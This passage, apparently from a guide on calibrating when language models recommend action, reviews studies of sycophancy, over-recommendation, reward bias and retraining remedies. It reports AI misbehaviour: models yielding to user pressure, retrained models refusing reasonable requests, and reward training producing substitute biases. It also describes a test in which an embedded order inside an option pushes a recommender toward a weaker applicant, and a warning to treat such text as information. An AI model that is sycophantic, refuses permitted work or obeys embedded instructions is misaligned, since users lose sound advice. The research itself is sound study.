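A test of sycophancy comes closer to isolating the effect of demonstrations. In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) mainly studied a way of changing a model's internal activity, and used few-shot prompts as a comparison. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The questions came from separate sets of claims about language tasks, requests for feedback and mathematics problems.

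The prompts contained either three or eight examples. In some, the user suggested a wrong answer and the model corrected it. In others, the user was right and the model agreed. All the examples included step-by-step reasoning.

The paper credits few-shot prompting with average gains of 11.7 percentage points in honest answers and 13.4 points in reduced sycophancy. It describes these as averages of the largest gain for each model and question set. Recalculating them from the paper's full results gives about 16 and 18 points instead. Both versions flatter the method, because they choose the best of four prompts after seeing the results. A developer who settles on one prompt beforehand should expect something closer to these averages, calculated from the same results:

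| Examples in the prompt | Change in honest answers | Change in sycophantic answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 corrections | +5.4 points | −8.1 points |
| 8 corrections | +3.2 points | −3.9 points |
| 3 honest agreements | +9.2 points | −10.6 points |
| 8 honest agreements | +10.9 points | −13.1 points |

Surprisingly, the examples of agreement worked better than the examples of correction. Perhaps the reasoning in the examples helped the models more than seeing a user corrected. With eight examples of agreement, Qwen's honest answers on the feedback questions also rose from 18.1% to 74.3%, and this single result accounts for more than half of the 10.9-point average.

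Corrections in the prompt sometimes made a model more likely to give the user's wrong answer. On the claims about language tasks, Llama gave that answer 53.1% of the time without examples, 66.7% with three corrections and 65.4% with eight. Gemma's rate on the same claims fell from 74.4% to 43.9% with three corrections, but returned to 74.4% with eight.

In four of Gemma's six results with eight examples, both percentages are identical to those without examples, which is suspicious and could be a copying error. The baselines are also uncertain. Another table in the paper lists Llama's sycophancy on the same claims, without any intervention, as 86.4% instead of 53.1%, a difference larger than most of the effects of the examples.

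Even with perfect records, the test would not show whether examples make a model better at judging when the user is right. The user always suggested a wrong answer, so a model that always contradicted the user would get a perfect score on two-option questions. Chen, Feng and colleagues warn that overcorrection could make a model reject valid opinions. Adding questions on which the user is right would reveal whether it does.

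### When more examples stop helping

In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) had six models sort 300 messages that patients had sent to an online medical service into four categories: self-care, a routine visit, review by a clinician within 24 to 48 hours, or emergency care. Every prompt defined the four categories and included either no examples, one example of each category, or three of each.

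The table gives macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the four answers so that rare answers count as much as common ones.

| Model | No examples | 4 examples | 12 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.374 | 0.422 | 0.475 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.375 | 0.351 | 0.464 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.385 | 0.444 | 0.437 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.362 | 0.332 | 0.404 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.260 | 0.246 | 0.286 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.350 | 0.342 | 0.370 |
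| Average | 0.351 | 0.356 | 0.406 |

Four of the six models did worse with four examples than with none, but all six did better with twelve than with none. Qwen3-8B did best with four. Most scores have 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.05, so some smaller differences could be due to chance.

A single example of each answer doesn't show which detail decided that answer. In one of the four examples, a patient who has had three heart attacks becomes breathless when lying down and improves on sitting up. The answer is review within 24 to 48 hours, although the definition of an emergency in the same prompt includes severe shortness of breath. A model might wrongly infer that improvement on sitting up makes a case less urgent, or that heart trouble in general isn't an emergency. More examples can rule out some of these inferences, which may be why twelve worked better than four.

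Zhou and Li chose clear cases as examples, so the prompts did little to show the boundaries between answers. They suspect this helps explain why the models remained poor at identifying messages that needed review within 24 to 48 hours. No model's F1 for that answer exceeded 0.341, even at its best setting. The correct answers were also debatable, because two researchers decided them without a clinician, changing 38% of the labels another model had proposed.

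The models recommended too much care far more often than too little. With twelve examples, GPT-4o-mini chose too low a level of care for 5.3% of messages. Published comparisons between models imply that it was right for about 41%, so it must have chosen too high a level for about 54%. When GPT-4o-mini and Llama both chose self-care, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 26% when both chose review within 24 to 48 hours.

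Some of this excess was deliberate, because the prompt told models to choose the more urgent answer when in doubt. The examples could have added to it, because each answer had the same number of examples even though 48% of the messages called for self-care and only 9% for emergency care. A model that took the examples as a guide to how common each answer is would have chosen emergency care too often. But Zhou and Li report the direction of errors only for each model's best setting, so readers can't tell whether adding examples made the models more or less inclined to recommend care.

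More examples did not reliably help in the sycophancy test either. Going from three corrections to eight increased honest answers in five of the nine combinations of model and question set and reduced them in four. A college therefore cannot safely assume in advance how many examples to use. It could try several numbers on one group of students, use both error rates to choose one, and then check the chosen prompt on a second group. Without the second group, it would overstate the benefit, just as the averages that use only the best of four prompts do.

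### Eight prompts

A college could test what demonstrations contribute by comparing eight prompts, one for each combination of including or omitting the instruction, the definition and the demonstrations. The instruction would say that most students need no action, the definition would give the limits on marks and lateness, and the demonstrations would be pairs like those above. The model, the temperature and the students would stay the same, and tutors who had not seen the definition would supply the reference standard.

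The results below are invented, but they show what such a test could reveal:

| Instruction | Definition | Demonstrations | False-recommendation rate | Miss rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | 50% | 7% | 1.5 |
| Yes | – | – | 16% | 31% | 1.5 |
| – | Yes | – | 16% | 7% | 2.5 |
| – | – | Yes | 23% | 11% | 2.0 |
| Yes | Yes | – | 4% | 23% | 2.5 |
| Yes | – | Yes | 7% | 31% | 2.0 |
| – | Yes | Yes | 11% | 11% | 2.5 |
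| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4% | 23% | 2.5 |

The college finds the average effect of one part by comparing the four prompts that include it with the four that don't. Here the definition raises the average d′ from 1.75 to 2.5, while the instruction leaves it unchanged and only makes the model's responses more conservative. The demonstrations raise d′ by 0.5, but only without a definition. In this example, a college that already had a good definition could leave the demonstrations out.

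Atkinson's comparison of arm A with arm G is like comparing only the first and last rows of the invented results. Between those two rows, needless recommendations fall sharply and misses more than triple. The comparison does not show that the definition improved the model's judgement or that the instruction caused most of the extra misses. The third prompt, which uses the definition alone, produces a third as many misses as the last one, but a college that compared only the first and last rows would never have tried it.

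The college should run each of the four prompts that contain demonstrations with two sets of examples, which brings the total to twelve. Half of the answers would be "no action" in the balanced set, and three quarters would be in the unbalanced set. If the model is using the rule, the two sets should give similar results. If it is copying the proportion of each answer in the examples, the unbalanced set will lower the false-recommendation rate and raise the miss rate. Shuffling the examples between runs would keep the last example's answer from distorting the comparison.

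In a test of 1,000 students, 300 of whom need action, a miss rate of 31% has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. The test could detect the larger differences in the table, but it would need more students to distinguish a miss rate of 7% from one of 11% with confidence. Testing every prompt on the same students helps, because the college can then count how many individual answers changed in each direction.

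Some of the students should be of types that appear in none of the examples. One might have a mark of 70 and no late work, but have written to the college that she is thinking of leaving. She closely resembles the students in the "no action" examples, so a model that matches her to the nearest example will recommend no action. Another might have a mark of 52 because she missed one assignment through illness, and already have a tutor helping her catch up. She resembles the students who need action, but a further call would add nothing. The college should report both error rates separately for these students, since a few dozen of them would hardly affect the overall rates.

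## When to change the training or move the decision out of the model

If a college's best prompt still produces too many needless calls or too many misses, a developer with access to the model's weights can retrain it or adjust its internal activity while it runs. A developer without that access can have the language model explain the case and another program choose the action. These stronger remedies take more work than changing a prompt, and they may still only shift the model's threshold.

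### Prompts and stronger remedies compared

In *Your AI, On a Dial*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested prompts and an internal adjustment on the same investment decisions. They gave five open models equal amounts of favourable and unfavourable evidence about each of 427 companies, and required them to choose between buying and selling the shares. A score of +1 means a model always bought, −1 that it always sold, and 0 that it did each equally often.

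The researchers tried three prompts. The first told the model which way it had leaned in earlier tests and asked it to correct for this. The second gave it the role of an analyst with no preference for either choice, and the third removed the company's name. The internal adjustment added a constant to a single neuron, one of many thousands of values that a model computes as it reads and writes. They searched for a neuron and constant that balanced purchases and sales.

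| Model | Unchanged | Told of its lean | Analyst role | Name removed | One neuron adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.58 | +0.49 | +0.27 | +0.40 | −0.01 |
| Llama-4-Scout | +0.62 | −0.55 | −0.18 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | +0.10 | +0.67 | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.00 | +0.86 | +0.34 | +0.29 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-24B | −0.03 | +1.00 | +0.50 | +0.65 | −0.03 |

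Telling a model about its lean gave the most erratic results. Qwen barely changed, Llama went from buying often to selling often, and Mistral, which had been balanced, bought every time. For balanced models, the researchers had a milder wording that stated only that tests had found no strong lean. If Mistral received that wording, even a reminder that looks harmless can distort a model's decisions.

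The neuron had an unfair advantage, because the researchers tuned its constant on the same 427 companies and did not tune the prompts. They did, however, check what the adjustment changed. They varied the evidence from entirely unfavourable to entirely favourable and fitted

score = tanh(k × (x − δ))

Here x is the balance of the evidence, δ is the balance at which the model buys and sells equally often, and k measures how sharply its choices respond to evidence. The adjustment corrected the threshold δ, bringing it close to zero, and barely changed k. For Qwen, δ moved from −0.35 to 0.02 and k from 1.81 to 1.98. For Llama, δ moved from −0.32 to 0.04 and k from 2.08 to 1.99.

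A balanced total can hide many changed answers. Balancing DeepSeek's decisions required a net shift of only about 4%, but 21% changed, which implies that roughly 13% went from buy to sell and 8% went the other way. The models also couldn't answer "hold", so even a balanced model recommended a trade every time. The study shows only how to correct a lean between two actions, so a college would have to repeat the exercise with "no action" as one of the choices.

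The constant would also need resetting for each task. The neutral setting for Qwen was −11.4 in this test and −34.4 when Qwen first searched company earnings calls for its own evidence. But the neuron's effect held steady when Park and colleagues lengthened the input from about 550 to 16,000 tokens (word fragments), whereas an instruction to be pessimistic became less effective. A college that puts its definition of "no action" at the start of a long conversation should therefore test whether the definition still works at that length.

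Retraining did not clearly beat prompting on personal questions. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied answers that give the user a decision, an interpretation or a script. Advising someone who asks "Should I do a PhD?" to do one counts as such an answer, but describing PhD programmes or helping them reflect does not. In one version of the prompt, the researchers told the model that the user wanted to work the matter out alone. They also retrained four open models with direct preference optimization, using about 6,800 questions for which another model had written a less decisive answer.

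Both remedies cut verdicts by similar amounts on questions that had originally received a verdict. The prompt had to state the user's goal; asking models to think about users' long-term goals was not enough. When the researchers let models work out the goal, the commercial ones inferred in 47% to 58% of cases that the user wanted a fast answer.

The models that gave the fewest verdicts also received the lowest quality scores from a reward model. This is weak evidence of worse advice, since reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores even when hedging is appropriate. People also tended to prefer the original verdict, choosing the retrained model's answer 46% of the time. When asked which answer would help them develop their own interpretation, they chose the retrained model's 53% of the time, which could be due to chance.

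Even this mild preference for verdicts could undo the repair if a developer later ran reward training on it. With a 54–46 split and β = 0.1, the formula for the best solution multiplies the odds of a verdict by about five. The study also didn't judge whether each verdict was justified. If someone asks whether to drive after six drinks, a model that now helps them reflect instead of giving a plain "no" has got worse.

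In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a warning prompt and fine-tuning on the same kind of task, but on different models. Each model had to pick the best of several options, such as job applicants, when the best was only slightly better than the others. The researchers then added a misleading cue, such as an endorsement from a chief executive, to a weaker option.

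They warned GPT-4o to check claims of authority, disregard popularity and prestige, and treat any instructions inside an option as information. With the warning, the cue lowered accuracy by an average of 3.0 percentage points instead of 11.5 across nine combinations of cue and task. They also fine-tuned two smaller models on 50 recruitment cases with written reasoning and tested them on 150 others. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each remedy recovered in recruitment.

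| Misleading cue | GPT-4o, warning prompt | Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuning | DeepSeek-14B, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement by an authority | 6.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Prestigious background | 9.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| Embedded order to choose this applicant | 21.0 | 14.7 | 7.3 |

The remedies can't be ranked from these figures, because the models differ and so does the amount each had to recover. But the figures do show that a paragraph of warnings can recover most of the loss in a capable model. Fine-tuning also raised Qwen's average accuracy without any misleading cue from 67.0% to 72.8%, while DeepSeek's barely changed.

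The cues always favoured a weaker option, so ignoring every endorsement would have been a good strategy, even though real endorsements sometimes carry information. Tang and colleagues report no test of the warning on cases where the best applicant had the endorsement. Such a test would show whether GPT-4o had become better at judging endorsements or only more likely to discount them. Every case also had an option worth recommending, so a model never had to answer "none of these".

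### Resisting pressure without refusing to learn

A model that has correctly recommended no action should keep its answer if the adviser replies, "I think she needs a tutor. Are you sure?" If the recommendation was wrong and the adviser supplies a record of missed assignments, the model should change its answer. A remedy that makes the model less likely to change its answers would help in the first case and hurt in the second.

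In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to suggestions with and without support. When a model's first answer was right, they suggested a wrong one without giving a reason and counted how often the model accepted it. When its first answer was wrong, they supplied a note supporting the right one and counted how often the model corrected itself. Before any retraining, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 70.5% of the wrong suggestions and corrected 60.7% of its wrong answers, averaged over four sets of questions.

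They then retrained four models with direct preference optimization in three ways: to resist pressure, to accept evidence, or to do both. Each cell below gives the percentage-point change in how often Llama-3.1-8B gave way to pressure, followed by the change in how often it corrected itself. A good remedy lowers the first rate and raises the second.

| Questions | Trained to resist | Trained to accept evidence | Trained to do both |
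|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 and +0.1 | +20.7 and +7.8 | −20.8 and +11.9 |
| Facts about lesser-known subjects | −41.9 and +9.6 | −26.4 and +11.5 | −46.9 and +13.5 |
| True-or-false claims | −32.9 and −53.7 | +4.2 and −12.5 | −26.4 and +0.9 |
| Algebra problems | −25.9 and −18.3 | +11.7 and +15.0 | +11.1 and +7.3 |

Training on both kinds of case worked best for this model, improving both behaviours on three of the four question sets. Results for the other models were less consistent. Across all four models, training to resist pressure succeeded in 12 of 16 model and question-set combinations, but in 9 of those 12 it also made the model worse at using evidence. Training on both kinds of case improved some measures and worsened others in 7 of the 16. Qwen3-8B rarely gave way to pressure before training, and training it to resist made it give way more often on all four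 sets.

Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone had similar drawbacks. Training to resist reduced giving way in 13 combinations, but in 9 of them it also made the model worse at using evidence. The researchers also tried adjusting the models' internal activity, after separating the direction linked to giving way from the one linked to accepting evidence. This raised the number of settings that improved the use of evidence without increasing giving way from 5 to 10 out of 36. But the test had only about 120 questions, so several of the gains amount to a single extra correct answer.

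The two behaviours seem hard to separate because they share many neurons. This fits the earlier pruning experiment, where making models less deferential also made them harder to correct.

Some of the apparent loss of learning may be harmless. On true-or-false claims, a model that switches its answer after any reply will correct all its mistakes but also abandon all its correct answers. Llama came close to this before retraining, when it abandoned correct answers 91% of the time and corrected wrong ones 80% of the time. Much of the 53.7-point fall could therefore reflect an end to automatic switching. Ma and colleagues used only notes that supported the right answer, so a model that believed every note would get a perfect score for accepting evidence. Adding misleading notes would distinguish models that evaluate the notes from models that believe all of them.

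All four models also corrected themselves less often, by 7 to 15 points on average, when the researchers presented the same note as the user's own opinion, beginning with "I think". An adviser who types in the missed assignments may therefore influence the model less than a college record containing the same facts, even before anyone trains the model to resist advisers.

### Repairing the reward

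Retraining a model after reward training does not change the original reward. A developer who controls reward training can instead try to correct the reward, either by discounting the raters' less reliable choices or by removing a known bias from the reward model.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, took the first approach. An LLM judge estimates the probability D that a bias explains a rater's choice. A formula converts this into a weight:

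w = sigmoid(k × (θ − D))

The threshold θ sets where discounting begins, and k sets how abruptly the weight falls. The reward model then learns from

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(w × (rA − rB))

A choice with a weight near zero has almost no influence on the rewards. Suppose three raters prefer a needless tutor call and one prefers "no action", and the judge gives D = 0.9 to the first three choices and 0.1 to the fourth. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, the first three choices each get a weight of 0.018 and the fourth gets 0.982. Early in training, the one sound choice has about 18 times as much influence as the other three combined. If the judge can't tell the choices apart and gives them all D = 0.5, the three choices for the tutor call still outweigh the one for "no action".

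The researchers tested this on questions designed to elicit 29 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which a first impression has too much influence. They simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Before reward training, Mistral-7B gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. Ordinary reward training reduced this to 1.8%, because the model learned the majority's preference and exaggerated it. With weighted choices, the model gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time.

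The gain depended heavily on how well the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 biases the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, weighting raised accuracy by over 80 points compared with ordinary training. For the four it recognised less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. Weighting could therefore fail for the tutor call unless the judge first learns to spot needless interventions. Horter and colleagues compared their weights with fixed and random ones, but not with training on the judge's own choices, so it is unclear how much the raters contributed.

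Removing a bias from the reward model can create a different problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B with a penalty on long answers. The strongest setting deducted 8 points of reward per 100 tokens, so an answer lost 2 points for including a 25-token caveat. The penalty shortened answers as intended, from an average of 204 tokens to 170, but the model's stated confidence rose from 80% to 84% and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty barely changed either figure, so the penalty caused the damage. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so testing only with those would not have revealed the problem.

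The explanation is that reward training favours whatever still earns reward. Once length is expensive, the model can gain by dropping caveats. The same could happen with advice. Suppose a model starts by recommending a tutor call for 30% of students who need nothing, a reminder for 10%, and no action for 60%. Raters prefer either action to doing nothing by 60 to 40, and the developer trains with β = 0.1. To stop the needless calls, the developer then subtracts 0.8 from the reward for calls alone:

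| | Tutor call | Reminder | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| After training, no penalty | 73% | 24% | 3% |
| After training, calls penalised | 0.1% | 91% | 9% |

An audit that counted only tutor calls would report almost complete success, although 91% of these students would still receive advice they don't need.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot rule out this kind of failure. Their proof uses four starting models with the same reward model, correction and test answers. The test scores are identical, but training really improves one model and gives others a new bias or makes them worse. The outcome depends on which answers the trained model writes, and a fixed set doesn't contain them. They also surveyed 30 published corrections and found none that reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias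 without creating another.

A penalty on length could also favour answers that agree with the user. In about 14,000 answers to Reddit users whom others had judged to be at fault, those that sided with the user were about 125 characters shorter. However, the training experiment found no significant change in sycophancy. A developer who corrects a reward for advice should retrain the model with it, or at least use it to select among the model's answers, and then measure each type of action, the firmness of the wording and the miss rate in the resulting answers.

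### Letting a classifier decide

A college can also move the decision out of the language model. A classifier, a smaller program trained on labelled records, estimates which action would help, and the language model explains the decision to the adviser. The college can then set the threshold openly as c / (b + c) and change it without retraining anything.

The difficulty is finding the right labels. Past results show who failed, but the college needs to know whom a call would help. These invented figures show the difference:

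| Students | Fail without a call | Fail with a call | Failures prevented per 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark of 68, work on time | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Mark of 45, work two weeks late | 40% | 30% | 10 |
| Mark of 20, no activity for a month | 95% | 94% | 1 |

A classifier trained to predict failure would send tutors to the third group first, where they would achieve little. If tutors have always called the second group, the 30% failure rate in old records is the rate with calls, so the classifier will also underestimate how many of these students would fail without one.

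To learn what a call changes, the classifier needs results for similar students who did and did not receive one. The most reliable source is a trial that randomly assigns calls among students for whom the right choice is uncertain. Such a trial would need about 350 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 40% to 30% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting smaller differences would take many more. Atkinson's supervised arms did not need these results because they learned a written rule, so their close match with that rule does not show that any student did better.

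When experts or rules supply the labels, the classifier also learns their mistakes. Suppose tutors wrongly label 30% of the students who need nothing as needing a call, and all of these students have marks between 60 and 65. The classifier will learn to recommend calls for students in that range. It could agree perfectly with the tutors and still recommend a call for 30% of the students who need nothing.

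Random mistakes in the labels do less harm when the cut-off is high. With such mistakes, the classifier would learn a 30% probability for every student who needs nothing. At a cut-off of 50%, the college would still call none of these students, but at b = 4 and c = 1 the cut-off is 20%, and it would call them all. Rechecking a few hundred labels more carefully would let the college estimate the error rate and correct the probabilities.

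The language model still has to explain a choice it did not make, and it may invent a convincing reason. The college can reduce this risk by giving the model the facts that most affected the classifier's decision and telling it to use only those. It should also have the model flag information that the classifier cannot read, such as a message from a student who is thinking of leaving. A person should then review the case, because letting the language model overrule the classifier would bring back the model's original threshold.

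### Choosing a remedy

The choice depends first on how well the model already ranks cases that support a recommendation above cases that don't. If it ranks them well, moving the threshold for making a recommendation is enough, and retraining may add side effects for little benefit. If it ranks them badly, it needs better information, better definitions or training on both kinds of case.

| What the developer has | Remedy to try first | What to check |
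|---|---|---|
| No labels and no access to weights | A definition of each answer, with a person approving every action | Cases where the model recommended nothing, as well as those where it recommended action |
| A few hundred labelled cases | The model's probability for each case, with a cut-off set outside the model | Both error rates on cases not used to set the cut-off |
| Labelled cases and the weights | Fine-tuning on cases that need action and cases that don't | Whether the model still changes its answer when it gets good evidence |
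| Control of reward training | Raters who can see the evidence, then weighting or correction of the reward | Other kinds of advice that may have replaced the one corrected |
| Results for similar people with and without the action | A classifier that decides | Groups for whom the labels may be wrong |

Fine-tuning a model only on cases where it should hold back is risky, even with many labels. The models that Chen, Gao and colleagues retrained this way also refused some reasonable requests.

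The relative cost of the two mistakes then determines whether a remedy is worth adopting. With b and c as before, a remedy that only raises the threshold is worth adopting when

needless actions removed / misses added > b / c

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the cautious instruction removed 239 needless actions and added 73 misses. It is therefore worth using if a college considers a miss less than about 3.3 times as bad as a needless action. A college that considers misses worse than that would do better to improve how well the system distinguishes cases that need action from those that don't.

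When one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, the developer can also combine two systems. Suppose a language model and a classifier each recommend action in 20% of the cases that don't need it and miss 10% of those that do. If their mistakes are independent, acting only when both recommend it cuts the false-recommendation rate to 4% but raises the miss rate to 19%, which might suit a risky operation. Acting when either recommends it cuts the miss rate to 1% but raises the false-recommendation rate to 36%, which might suit a cheap test for a dangerous illness. In practice the two systems will often be wrong about the same cases, especially if both learned from the same labels, so the developer should measure the combined error rates before relying on the combination.
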